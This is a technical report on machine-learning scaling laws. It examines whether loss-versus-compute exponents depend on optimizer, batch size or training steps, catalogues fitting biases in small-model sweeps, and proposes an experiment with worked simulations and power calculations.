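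Under the one-third mechanism, the loss falls because the output layer's weights keep growing. Hägele and colleagues' recipe prevents that growth by holding each row of the layer at a fixed length, though the scores can still spread out if other parts of the network change scale, such as the normalization before the output layer. If training with fixed lengths has the same exponent as ordinary training, growth of the output weights doesn't determine the exponent.

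Ramani and Jain (2026) argue in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* that the exponent depends on the optimizer. Their experiments use random-feature regression instead of language models. They trained models with up to 5,000 features and fitted the loss at the five largest sizes as a power of model size. For data whose spectrum they consider typical of language, the exponent was 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with the natural gradient, which corrects for differences in variance between input directions. A stand-in for Muon also gave 0.31.

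This difference probably reflects the number of training steps. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, mostly with learning rates from a fixed formula, while the natural gradient solved the regression exactly in one step. Both minimize the same squared error, so gradient descent would approach nearly the same solution if it ran long enough. With a fixed number of steps, larger models stay further from that solution, which flattens the curve. Ramani and Jain say the effect is more than a difference in speed, but they don't report how the exponents change with more steps. Their result is stronger evidence that limiting the number of steps can change a fitted exponent than that the optimizer changes the exponent once every setting is tuned. They propose training GPT-2-sized models with AdamW and Muon to test whether the result carries over to language models.

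No study in this report retuned batch size for both optimizers at every scale, so the evidence from language models doesn't show whether the optimizers share an exponent once every setting is tuned.

### Power laws in the data

The main rival explanation is that the exponent comes from power laws in the data, such as those in the frequencies of different language features. Random-feature models are one version. In another, Cagnetta and colleagues use the statistics of natural language to predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19.

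Liu and Gore accept that this prediction matches early language-model training, and propose that the two theories describe different stages. Early on, the model spreads its probability over many tokens, softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the slope steepens to about one third. If so, the exponent measured in a scaling study depends on how far its models were trained, and a series of short runs could give a shallower slope than a series of long ones.

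To distinguish the two views, an experimenter could train the same architecture on texts whose features have different frequency distributions, tune every setting at each budget, and compare the slopes. If power laws in the data set the exponent, the slopes should stay different however long the runs are. If softmax sets it, the slopes should differ at first and then all approach one third. Bahri and colleagues found that changing the input data strongly affected the exponent, which favors the first view, but their experiments used images rather than text.

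Such a test would need a wide range of budgets. Lee and colleagues gave the inputs of their softmax layer a power-law spectrum. With a steep spectrum, the exponent for tuned SGD was 0.41 over all budgets but 0.34 over the last tenfold increase in data. Someone who stopped the experiment earlier would have concluded that the data determined the exponent.

In the softmax theory, the data can also change the final exponent in one way. If near-ties between classes become rarer in proportion to the gap δ as it shrinks, the tuned data exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If they disappear faster than that, it approaches 1. The exponent is still the same for every optimizer. Measuring how often a trained language model's top two tokens are nearly tied could therefore test the theory without a new scaling study. Real text complicates this test because the next token is often uncertain, so the best weights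 have a finite size, and Lee and colleagues expect the one-third law to hold only over an intermediate range of training.

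## Why do sweeps of small models give unreliable exponents?

Nearly all the exponents in this debate come from small models, because a sweep over batch size and learning rate takes hundreds of runs. An exponent from such a sweep can be wrong because of the runs or because of the fit. The runs are at fault if the experimenter trained some models worse than necessary, which makes their losses too high, as happened with the long warmup and oversized batches behind the Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement. Fixing this requires new runs. If the losses are sound, the curve fitted to them may still be wrong, or may be only one of many that fit. Refitting the same losses can correct a wrong curve.

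### Settings copied from larger models

Step Law comes from models with at least 59 million parameters. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* tests it on models of 255,000 to 2.03 million parameters, not counting embeddings, trained on simple synthetic stories. The main fit uses 815 runs across 25 combinations of model size and token budget, each with its own grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The budgets range from 8.4 million to 537 million tokens.

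Step Law's formula gave learning rates 2.4 to 6.6 times too high, averaging 5.0 times for the smallest models and 3.3 times for the largest. In the first 12 cells, Step Law's settings raised the loss by a median of 3.6 percent. If the loss rises most for the smallest models, copied settings make the loss curve too steep. An increase of 3.6 percent at the bottom of a hundredfold range of compute, and none at the top, would add 0.008 to the slope of total loss. That is a fifth of the slope of 0.037 that the refitted Chinchilla law gives between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters.

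The best batch size also grew faster than in Step Law, as D^0.931 (95 percent interval 0.860 to 0.994) rather than D^0.571. The difference could come from the size of the models, the range of token budgets or the experimental setup.

Model size is the least likely cause. Adding it to the batch-size formula didn't improve the fit, and two extra cells with 5-million-parameter models had similar optimal batch sizes.

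The range of budgets is a better explanation. Step Law's budgets start at 2 billion tokens, so the two ranges don't overlap, and one power law may not fit both. At 537 million tokens, Step Law predicts a batch of 56,000 tokens, and the measured optima are between 47,000 and 58,000. At 8.4 million tokens, it predicts 5,200, about five times the measured optimum of 1,020. The best number of steps (tokens divided by batch size) averaged between 7,000 and 11,000 at every budget. Shuai and colleagues saw a similar pattern below 10 billion tokens.

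The setup also differs from Step Law's in several ways. Warmup lasted 5 percent of each run instead of 2,000 steps, but this difference should make Step Law's rule steeper, and it is actually shallower.

The choice of batch sizes is a more serious problem, because the tested values rose with the token budget. Loss changes little around the optimum, so noise can put the apparent optimum almost anywhere in the tested range. If that range rises in proportion to D, it pulls the fitted exponent towards 1. The interval of 0.860 to 0.994 comes from resampling the 25 cells, and every run used the same random seed, so the interval doesn't account for this error.

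An error this large makes the batch-size exponent useless for correcting a fixed-batch series. Under the three-term law, the ratio of the fixed-batch exponent to the tuned one is 2.3 with Step Law's batch-size exponent but 14 with 0.931. Across the interval, the ratio ranges from 7 to 167.

### Several settings changed together

Maximal update parameterization (μP) adjusts initial weights and learning rates to a model's width, so that roughly the same base learning rate works at every width. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds a model-size exponent of about 0.50 with μP and about 0.35 with the standard parameterization. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that μP uses parameters more efficiently.

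The two sets of runs also differ in batch size and context length. The μP runs used 100 sequences of 50 tokens per batch, and the standard runs used 512 sequences of 100 tokens. The first two exponents in the table are the paper's averages, and the compute exponent is calculated from them.

| Setup | Tokens per batch | Model-size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
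| Standard, 2 layers | 51,200 | 0.354 | 0.511 | 0.209 |
| μP, 2 layers | 5,000 | 0.501 | 0.408 | 0.225 |
| μP, 4 layers | 5,000 | 0.506 | 0.362 | 0.211 |

The data exponent fell as the model-size exponent rose, so the compute exponent hardly changed. The μP exponents also vary between token budgets, with a standard deviation of 0.125 for the two-layer models, almost as large as the 0.15 difference between the parameterizations. These runs therefore can't show whether parameterization, batch size or context length changed the model-size exponent.

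The paper also points out that small models often do badly because they are hard to train, even when they have enough parameters to represent a better solution. Perfect tuning at every size might therefore remove the power law in model size. Tuning that mainly helps small models makes the curve shallower, so the measured exponent depends partly on how thoroughly the experimenter tuned the models.

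### Too few batch sizes in each sweep

Even well-trained models give a poor exponent if the fitting method discards most of the information in the runs. Schaipp tested this on Li and colleagues' data by keeping only one, two or three batch sizes for each model size and token budget, then refitting the growth of the optimal batch size. The direct fit draws a line through the best remaining batch size from each sweep, while the three-term law uses the loss of every remaining run.

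| Batch sizes kept per sweep | Combinations left | Direct fit | Three-term law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | 0.468 | 0.566 |
| Three | 102 | 0.455 | 0.580 |
| Two | 68 | 0.210 | 0.555 |
| One | 34 | 0.514 | 0.475 |

All these fits leave out the largest token budget for each model size, which is why the direct fit on the full sweeps gives 0.468 rather than 0.584.

When only two batch sizes are left, the better one may be far from the true optimum, and the direct fit cannot correct for this. Its exponent of 0.210 gives a batch size of 1.5 million tokens for a 10-trillion-token run, a tenth of Step Law's value. The three-term law can use two poor batch sizes because their losses show which is worse and by how much.

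In the last row, each sweep has only one batch size and nothing to compare it with, so the direct fit contains no information about the optimum. It still gives an exponent of 0.514, close to Step Law's 0.571, because the remaining batch sizes happened to grow with the token budget. A believable exponent can therefore come entirely from the experimenter's choice of which batch sizes to run. The same concern applies to the small-model recalibration.

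Stability under thinning doesn't make the three-term law right about the loss, since its tuned data exponent is probably still too low.

### Taking the lowest loss from a shrinking set

An experimenter traces a tuned envelope by taking the lowest loss at each token budget across all the batch sizes tried. Lee and colleagues point out that this biases the slope if fewer batch sizes are available at larger budgets.

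In the main softmax experiment, every run lasted 10,000 steps, and the fits used only the steps after 1,000. A run with batch size M therefore covers budgets of 1,000 × M to 10,000 × M examples. Up to four batch sizes cover a typical budget, but only the largest reaches budgets above 10 million examples. The lowest of four noisy losses tends to be lower than a single one, even if all four batch sizes are equally good. The envelope takes the lowest loss at each budget, so it is too low at small budgets, where there are more runs to choose from, and its slope is too shallow.

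The bias can matter for language models because their reducible loss is small. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats across equivalent runs, about the variation that Kaplan and colleagues report. The lowest of four runs is then about 0.021 nats below the average. If an experimenter does four runs at 20 billion tokens but only one at 2 trillion, and keeps the lowest loss at each, the refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.366 would appear as 0.353.

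Lee and colleagues avoid the bias by fitting all batch sizes together, with one shared slope and a separate level for each. A shared slope is reasonable for every optimizer they tested except SignGD. But because the method assumes a shared slope, it can't be used to test the fixed-batch claim.

### Different fits to the same runs

The original fit of the Chinchilla law had an error. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the original runs from the colors of points on a published chart, dropped five outliers and refitted the law.

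| Constant | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Allocation exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Compute exponent | 0.155 | 0.178 |

Correcting the fit raised the data exponent, β, by 28 percent without any new training. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the error values so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early. The published formula also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

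The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the study probably had fewer than 500. Their own interval is about 50 times as wide. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the refit implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

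A better search doesn't remove all the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

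Some of that spread comes from imperfect searches, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. The rest comes from the data. Using artificial losses, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two laws whose fitting errors were both within 1 percent of the minimum, but the compute requirements under the two laws differed by a factor of 75.

Readers can rarely check for such problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 provided analysis code. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained models above 2 billion parameters.

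### Choosing which checkpoints to include

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of data changes the allocation exponent. They trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, at a constant learning rate and about 4 million tokens per batch. They also trained versions with half the learning rate and versions with a cooldown. They estimated the exponent both by fitting a line to the sizes of the best models along the lower edge of the loss curves and by fitting the Chinchilla law to all the losses.

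| Checkpoints used | Exponent from the best models | Exponent from the Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Above 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| With cooldown | 0.597 | 0.699 |

The runs with half the learning rate end at 100 billion tokens, and those with a cooldown end at 110 billion, so the second row is the fairest comparison for both. Compared with that row, halving the learning rate changes the first method's exponent by 0.014, and the cooldown changes it by 0.098. The two methods' exponents differ by more than either change, even on the same checkpoints.

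The exponent of 0.799 probably comes from the cutoff, which excludes checkpoints below 120 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, even the largest model needs only 40 billion tokens, so every remaining checkpoint is over-trained. The best model at each compute budget is then the largest one that the budget can train on 120 billion tokens. Since C = 6ND, the size of that model grows in proportion to compute, which pushes the exponent towards 1.

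Fitting fewer models can raise or lower the exponent. McLeish and colleagues selected five of their Gemstones models that resembled five of Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla models, and matched the token counts. Fitting only these subsets raised the exponent from 0.513 to 0.612 for the Chinchilla data but lowered it from 0.697 to 0.632 for the Gemstones data. Schaeffer and colleagues perturbed the original Chinchilla analysis in several ways and concluded that its advice on dividing compute is robust, but their result concerns the full dataset, which is much larger than these subsets.

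A third common method trains models of several sizes at each compute budget, fits a parabola to their losses and takes its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* identifies biases that arise when the true loss curve is lopsided or the tested sizes aren't centered on the optimum. These biases make the allocation exponent wrong if they multiply the estimated best size by a factor that drifts as compute grows, but a constant factor doesn't affect it.

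### How an error in the floor tilts the slope

Suppose that the reducible loss R falls with a true exponent s, but the fitted floor is too high by an amount e. The experimenter then plots R − e instead of R. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how many nats the loss falls, but it makes the same fall a larger fraction of what remains. The local slope on log-log axes becomes

s × R/(R − e)

A floor set too high makes the curve too steep, and one set too low makes it too shallow. The table shows the effect of this error on the three models from the first section, whose true compute exponent is 0.178.

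| Error in the floor (nats) | Slope from 1 to 10 billion parameters | Slope from 10 to 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 too low | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| 0.05 too low | 0.161 | 0.143 |
| None | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 0.05 too high | 0.200 | 0.238 |
| 0.10 too high | 0.229 | 0.375 |

An error of 0.05 nats in the estimated loss floor is only about 2 percent of the total loss, and it is hard to detect with small models. A model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens is 1.62 nats above the floor, so the error changes its local slope by only 3 percent. A model with 100 billion parameters is 0.138 nats above the floor, so estimating the floor 0.05 nats too high makes the local slope 57 percent too steep. A sweep of small models can therefore fit well with the wrong floor and give a badly wrong slope for large ones.

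In the published fits, too, a lower floor goes with a smaller data exponent. The original Chinchilla fit had a floor 0.124 nats below that of the refit, and a smaller data exponent. Schaipp's three-term law has a floor of zero and gives a smaller data exponent than his direct fit.

### How a bend passes for a power law

A straight line on log-log axes can also fit the data closely while the true slope is changing. Suppose the reducible loss is the sum of two parts that are equal at some compute budget, one falling with compute C as C^(−0.1) and the other as C^(−0.3). Between a tenth of that budget and ten times it, the local slope falls from 0.223 to 0.177. A straight line through the two ends has a slope of 0.200 and is only 2.7 percent too high in the middle. If the reducible loss at the middle budget is 0.5 nats, the gap is 0.013 nats, which is less than the variation between random seeds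 in Kaplan and colleagues' runs. Extending the line to a budget 1,000 times larger than the top of the range gives a reducible loss that is 29 percent too low.

The curve can bend at either end. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* describes curves that start almost flat, near the performance of an untrained model, before following a power law.

The 2025 paper notes that simple power laws can't reproduce this shape because they have no inflection point. If the smallest models in a sweep are still on the flat part, the fitted slope is too shallow. A fixed batch size can also flatten the curve later, as the token budget grows.

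*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits the bend explicitly by joining several power-law segments with smooth or sharp breaks, and reports accurate extrapolation. But with enough segments, the formula can match any smooth curve in one variable, so a close fit doesn't prove that a break is real. The Chinchilla runs may also contain more than one slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits each model size separately and finds that most data exponents fall between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.367 for all sizes together. These exponents also depend on which part of the data the fit includes.

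Ferbach and colleagues model loss as a floor plus two power laws in compute. The floor is the same for every optimizer, but each optimizer has its own coefficients and pair of exponents, so the local slope of its curve changes with the compute budget. Whether one optimizer's curve is steeper than another's can therefore depend on the compute budget at which the experimenter compares them.

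## Which experiment would show whether the exponent depends on batch size or steps?

Most published scaling runs either kept the batch size constant or set it by a single rule, so their losses are consistent with more than one of the three claims from the opening section. A decisive experiment would include runs for which the claims predict different losses. It would fit a formula for each claim to the same runs, then compare how well each formula predicts runs left out of the fit.

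### Three rival models

For a model of fixed size, let F be the loss it would approach with unlimited data and steps, which is the irreducible loss plus the model-size term. The competing scaling laws differ in how the loss above F depends on batch size M, steps K and token budget D.

| Model | Formula | What batch size changes |
|---|---|---|
| Level | F + B_M/D^β | The coefficient only |
| Slope | F + B_M/D^(β_M) | The coefficient and the exponent |
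| Path | F + P/M^μ + Q/K^κ | The slope of any series off the tuned path |

The level model represents the coefficient claim, and the slope model represents the fixed-batch claim. The path model is the three-term law at one model size. Under this law, the tuned curve has a single exponent, while the slope of every other series depends on how M and K grow. The envelope claim is about the tuned curve's exponent, so testing it requires at least two training recipes.

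The models make different predictions for larger budgets. In the level model, the data terms of two batch sizes keep the same ratio, so the best batch size at 2 billion tokens is still the best at 200 billion. Most sweeps find that the best batch size grows with D, which contradicts this. The level model could still be a good approximation if the losses differ very little.

In the slope model, the curves for two batch sizes can cross once, and the ratio between their data terms then keeps growing. As the budget increases, the lowest loss comes from batch sizes with steeper curves, so the tuned curve should also become steeper. In the path model, each fixed-batch curve flattens as its batch becomes too small, and it touches the tuned curve only at the budget where that batch size is optimal. The tuned curve stays straight on log-log axes once F is subtracted.

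### The design, step by step

The table lists the steps in order. "New" marks a proposal without a direct precedent in the batch-size studies described so far.

| Step | Specification | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model sizes | 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters | Established |
| 2. Token budgets | 2, 6.3, 20, 63 and 200 billion | Established |
| 3. Batch sizes | 60,000, 190,000, 600,000, 1.9 million and 6 million tokens at every budget | Sweeps are established; using the same ratio for batch sizes and budgets is new |
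| 4. Schedule | A separate run for each budget, with decay matched to its length | Established by Hoffmann and colleagues |
| 5. Warmup | 5 percent of each run | Established in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* |
| 6. Tuning | Learning rate, β2 and weight decay in every cell, until the best value of each is inside the range | Established for each setting; new for all three across a whole grid |
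| 7. Seeds | One seed to choose the settings, two more to measure the loss | Repeats are established; separating the two uses is new |
| 8. Held-out runs | All runs at 200 billion tokens | Established by Schaipp |
| 9. Second recipe | A cap on steps, then a different schedule | New |

Each cell in the grid is one combination of model size, budget and batch size. According to Step Law, the optimal batch size rises from about 120,000 tokens at the smallest budget to 1.6 million at the largest, so the grid has batch sizes above and below the optimum at every budget.

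Separate runs take a lot of compute, and intermediate checkpoints would supply more data without further training. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites a finding by Choshen and colleagues that fitting to such checkpoints makes scaling laws considerably more accurate. But the learning rate is still high at checkpoints saved before the decay, so using them would mix the effect of the learning-rate schedule with the effect of the number of steps.

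Warmup has to be a fraction of each run because the number of steps in this grid ranges from 333 to 3.3 million. Step Law's 2,000-step warmup would be longer than the shortest runs and less than 0.1 percent of the longest.

A blog series shows why the best value must lie inside the tested range. In the first sweep, reported in *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, lucaslingle found that the optimal batch size grew only as D^0.30. But 7 of the 15 optima were at the smallest batch size tested, 65,536 tokens, so the true optima may have been lower. A later sweep of over 1,800 runs used a smaller minimum batch size, a finer grid of learning rates, and different token budgets. It gave an exponent fairly close to Step Law's 0.571, although 3 of the 20 optima were still at the edge. Porian and colleagues use a stricter rule for model size. They add simulated noise to the losses many times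 and drop a compute budget if more than half of the resulting optima are at the edge of the grid.

The lowest of several noisy losses is biased downward, so the two extra seeds provide a fresh, unbiased measurement of the loss at the chosen setting. "Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models" trains every model five times and averages the predictions, but that would take too much compute for the largest runs here.

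Holding out one budget tests extrapolation only in data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) held out three groups separately: larger models, larger budgets, and a few runs beyond both. The same division would show whether a batch-size model fails when extrapolating in data (D) or in model size (N).

### Which comparisons isolate batch size and steps?

Without repeated data, D = M × K, so ln D = ln M + ln K. A regression on all three logarithms has no unique solution, because adding 0.1 to the coefficients of ln M and ln K and subtracting 0.1 from the coefficient of ln D leaves every prediction unchanged. Changing the batch size also changes the number of steps or the amount of data, so the effect of batch size is well defined only if the experimenter states what stays constant.

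| Held constant | What changes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget D | M rises, K falls | The best way to split the tokens |
| Batch size M | K and D rise together | The benefit of more steps |
| Steps K | M and D rise together | The benefit of larger batches |

Comparisons at constant D locate the optimal batch size, but they can't show whether a large batch does badly because of its size or because it leaves too few steps. The other two comparisons measure κ and μ separately in the path model. In the proposed grid, each budget is 3.16 times the previous one, and so is each batch size. Moving up one budget and one batch size together keeps K constant, so all three comparisons use the same runs.

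### A simulation by hand

Invented losses show what goes wrong with a single batch size. Suppose the true law for one model size is

L = 2.0 + 20/M^0.3 + 22/K^0.4

The optimal batch size is then 0.58 × D^0.571, the same as in Step Law, and the tuned exponent is 0.3 × 0.4/(0.3 + 0.4) = 0.171. The law gives these losses:

| Batch size | 2 billion tokens | 6.3 billion | 20 billion | 63 billion | 200 billion |
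|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 3.079 | 2.953 | 2.873 | 2.823 | 2.791 |
| 190,000 | 3.063 | 2.863 | 2.737 | 2.658 | 2.608 |
| 600,000 | 3.227 | 2.911 | 2.711 | 2.585 | 2.505 |
| 1.9 million | 3.621 | 3.119 | 2.803 | 2.603 | 2.477 |
| 6 million | 4.339 | 3.544 | 3.043 | 2.726 | 2.527 |
| Optimal at each budget | 3.049 | 2.861 | 2.707 | 2.580 | 2.476 |

Now suppose an experimenter has only the row for 600,000 tokens and fits a floor plus a power of D. Subtracting each loss from the one before removes the floor and leaves drops of 0.3165, 0.1997, 0.1260 and 0.0795 nats. Each drop is 1.585 times the next. For a power law, that ratio is 3.162^β, so

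β = ln 1.585 / ln 3.162 = 0.40

Further drops would continue the same geometric series and add up to 0.136 nats, so the floor is 2.505 − 0.136 = 2.369. The complete fit is 2.369 + 4,505/D^0.40.

This fit matches all five losses exactly, but its exponent is 2.3 times the tuned exponent and its floor is 0.37 nats too high. These errors can't be detected from the series because the residuals are zero. For a tuned run on 10 trillion tokens, the fit predicts a loss of 2.398, whereas the true law gives 2.244. The prediction is too high, despite the steeper exponent, because the floor is too high.

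The full grid reveals the error. Suppose the experimenter knows that F is 2.0 and fits the level and slope models to the four smaller budgets, using straight lines on log-log axes. The slope model gives exponents of 0.08, 0.14, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.34, from the smallest batch size to the largest. The level model gives 0.21 for every batch size. At 200 billion tokens, the average error is 0.146 nats for the level model and 0.053 nats for the slope model. The slope model's predictions are too low for all five batch sizes because the real curves flatten. The path model has no error because it generated the data.

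Differences in real training runs would be smaller than in the simulation. In the simulation, using about four times the optimal batch size at 20 billion tokens raises the loss by 0.096 nats. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiment with 12.1 billion tokens, using four times the best batch size raised it by 0.029 nats. If the held-out errors shrink in the same proportion, they would be about 0.04 and 0.02 nats, which is still more than the noise in a carefully run experiment.

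### Analyzing the real runs

The analysis should fit each model twice, once with a floor shared by all batch sizes and once with a separate floor for each. A shared floor makes physical sense because batch size can't change the unpredictability of the text. Fitting separate floors shows whether the fixed-batch curves level off at different heights. In the simulation, the fixed-batch exponents range from 0.08 to 0.34 with the shared floor but are all 0.40 with separate floors, so a study should report both fits.

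An interaction term turns the comparison between the level and slope models into a single number:

ln(L − F) = c_M − (β₀ + β₁ ln M) × ln D

Each batch size has its own level c_M. If β₁ is zero, all batch sizes share the exponent β₀. In the simulation, the exponent rises by about 0.13 for each tenfold increase in batch size. Adding a (ln D)² term helps distinguish the slope model, whose curves are straight, from the path model, whose curves bend.

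Four runs are enough for a test that doesn't require F at all. Choose two batch sizes, M₁ and M₂, and train with each for K₁ and K₂ steps. If the batch and step terms simply add, extra steps lower the loss by the same amount at both batch sizes:

L(M₁, K₁) − L(M₁, K₂) = L(M₂, K₁) − L(M₂, K₂)

In the simulated table, going from 10,500 to 33,300 steps lowers the loss by 0.200 nats both with batches of 190,000 tokens (from 2 to 6.3 billion tokens in total) and with batches of 600,000 (from 6.3 to 20 billion). In the level model, the drop with the larger batches would be smaller if the two batch sizes perform about equally well. The test can't distinguish the two models far above the critical batch size, where the loss depends almost entirely on steps and both models predict equal drops.

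This use of the test is new, but Videau and colleagues did something similar with model size and data. In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on model size, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. The group estimated this derivative for the public Farseer runs and found that it was mostly negative and different from zero across the grid, which means larger models gained more from extra data than the law predicts.

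### A second functional form

The path model could fail because its formula is wrong, even if the idea behind it is right. One reason for suspicion is that the formula ties the tuned exponent to how sharply the loss rises around the optimal batch size. When the batch size is wrong by a factor r, the damage is about the same as losing this fraction of the tokens:

½(μ + κ)(ln r)²

Schaipp estimates that batch sizes within a fourfold range waste at most 5 percent of compute. If the optimum is in the middle, r is 2 at each end, and μ + κ is about 0.21. With an optimal batch size that grows as D^0.571, the tuned exponent is then 0.571 × 0.429 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05. The three-term law therefore can't combine such a flat optimum with a data exponent near one third. This may explain part of the gap between Schaipp's tuned exponent of 0.079 and the 0.336 from his direct fit.

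Videau and colleagues' law suggests a way to separate the two properties. They raise the sum of the model-size and data terms to a fitted power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The Chinchilla law is the new law with k = 1. On the Farseer runs, the new law reduced the average error from 1.48 to 0.47 percent for larger models, and from 1.98 to 0.88 percent for larger token budgets. For runs that were larger in both respects, the error fell only slightly on Farseer, from 2.46 to 2.31 percent, but fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent on the paper's own runs.

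The same change to the path model gives

L = F + (P/M^μ + Q/K^κ)^k

The tuned exponent is now k times its previous value, while the flatness of the optimum still depends only on μ + κ. To produce both a tuned exponent of one third and the flat optimum described above, k would have to be about 6.5. This form is a new proposal, and a k this large may be implausible. The four-run test would give early evidence, because if k is above 1, the extra steps help less when batches are larger.

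Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, use a more flexible formula that covers model size, data, steps and other training settings together. They find that when a setting's best value lies in the middle of a range, the loss follows the sum of a falling and a rising power law in that setting. The three-term law has the same shape in batch size at a fixed budget. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* avoids a formula for the loss surface by fitting a small neural network to the losses. Either method can show whether a conclusion depends on the chosen formula, but their flexibility makes them less reliable far outside the measured range.

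### Measuring the uncertainty

Resampling should draw whole runs at random, with replacement, and then repeat every step of the analysis, including the choice of learning rate and batch size. The uncertainty estimate then includes the chance of picking the wrong setting. Drawing individual checkpoints would make the result look too certain, because checkpoints from one run share the same random variation.

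Very different constants might fit the same runs almost equally well, and resampling wouldn't reveal this. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each box. It discards boxes that can't contain a near-best fit and divides the rest further. This gives a range guaranteed to contain the predictions of all near-best fits. If the ranges for the level and path models overlap at 200 billion tokens, the held-out runs can't separate the two models.

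The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends looking for patterns in the residuals. For this experiment, the most informative pattern would be a residual that changes sign as M passes the optimal batch size.

### How small a difference can five budgets detect?

The answer depends mainly on the noise in the loss and on whether the loss has the same floor at both batch sizes. To measure the noise, Porian and colleagues trained small models with seven seeds each and evaluated their models on 100 subsamples of the validation text. For losses below 3 nats, they settled on a standard deviation of 0.002 nats for RefinedWeb and 0.01 for OpenWebText2.

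Suppose the data term follows the refitted Chinchilla law. At the five budgets, it is R = 0.826, 0.542, 0.356, 0.233 and 0.153 nats. Changing the exponent by a small amount changes the loss by R × ln D times that amount, partly offset by a change in the coefficient. If the floor is known, the standard error of the exponent is

σ / √(Σ R² (x − x̄)²)

where σ is the noise, x is ln D, and x̄ is the average of x weighted by R². The sum under the root is 1.48, so the standard error is 0.82σ.

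If two batch sizes have similar losses and share one unknown floor, subtracting one loss curve from the other cancels the floor. The difference between their exponents then has a standard error of √2 × 0.82σ = 1.16σ. If each batch size has its own floor, a change in the fitted floor can offset a change in the fitted exponent, which raises the standard error to 4.35σ.

An experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent significance level if the difference is 2.8 standard errors. The table gives the smallest such difference for single runs.

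| Noise per run (nats) | Shared floor | Separate floors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.24 |

Averaging two seeds divides these values by 1.4. Sharing the floor improves precision as much as running 14 times as many seeds, but only if the assumption is correct.

The earlier critical-batch calculation predicted a fitted exponent of 0.435 instead of 0.366 between 1 and 100 billion tokens when the batch is held constant at 2 million tokens. This difference of about 0.07 is a realistic target for the experiment to detect. With a shared floor, an experiment with five budgets could just detect it at a noise level of 0.02 nats. With separate floors, the noise would have to be below 0.006 nats.

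If the five budgets covered only a factor of 10, from 2 to 20 billion tokens, the standard error with separate floors would be 2.6 times as large. More seeds don't reduce systematic tuning errors. If poor tuning raised the loss by 0.01 nats at the largest budget alone, the fitted exponent would fall by about 0.004 if the floor were known, but rise by about 0.017 if the floor were fitted too, because the fit would raise the floor and steepen the curve.

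### A cheap version with public runs

The dense Step Law runs from Li and colleagues already include several batch sizes and learning rates at budgets from 2 to 100 billion tokens. An experimenter can fit the rival models to the budgets up to 20 billion tokens and hold out the larger ones for testing. The four-run test is also possible, because the runs include budgets of 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens and batch sizes that successively double. Training on 2 and 4 billion tokens with a batch of 65,536 tokens takes about 30,500 and 61,000 steps, the same as training on 4 and 8 billion with a batch of 131,072.

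With Schaipp's constants, the additional steps should lower the loss by 0.077 nats at both batch sizes. If the level model is right, with β at 0.366 and the two batch sizes performing equally well, the second drop should be 22 percent (0.017 nats) smaller than the first. With noise of 0.002 nats per run, the test has a standard error of 0.004 nats, so one model size would be enough to distinguish the two predictions. Runs at other model sizes could confirm the result.

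The Step Law runs use a fixed 2,000-step warmup, which limits the batch sizes we can compare. If we keep only runs of at least 10,000 steps, so that warmup takes up no more than a fifth of training, only batch sizes up to 200,000 tokens have runs at all five budgets. According to Step Law, these sizes are at or below the optimum at nearly every budget, so we can test whether small batches flatten the curve but not whether large ones steepen it. Li and colleagues also kept β2 at 0.95 and weight decay at 0.1, which may put small batches at a disadvantage. A flatter small-batch curve could therefore come from poor tuning, while equal slopes would be clearer evidence against the fixed-batch claim.

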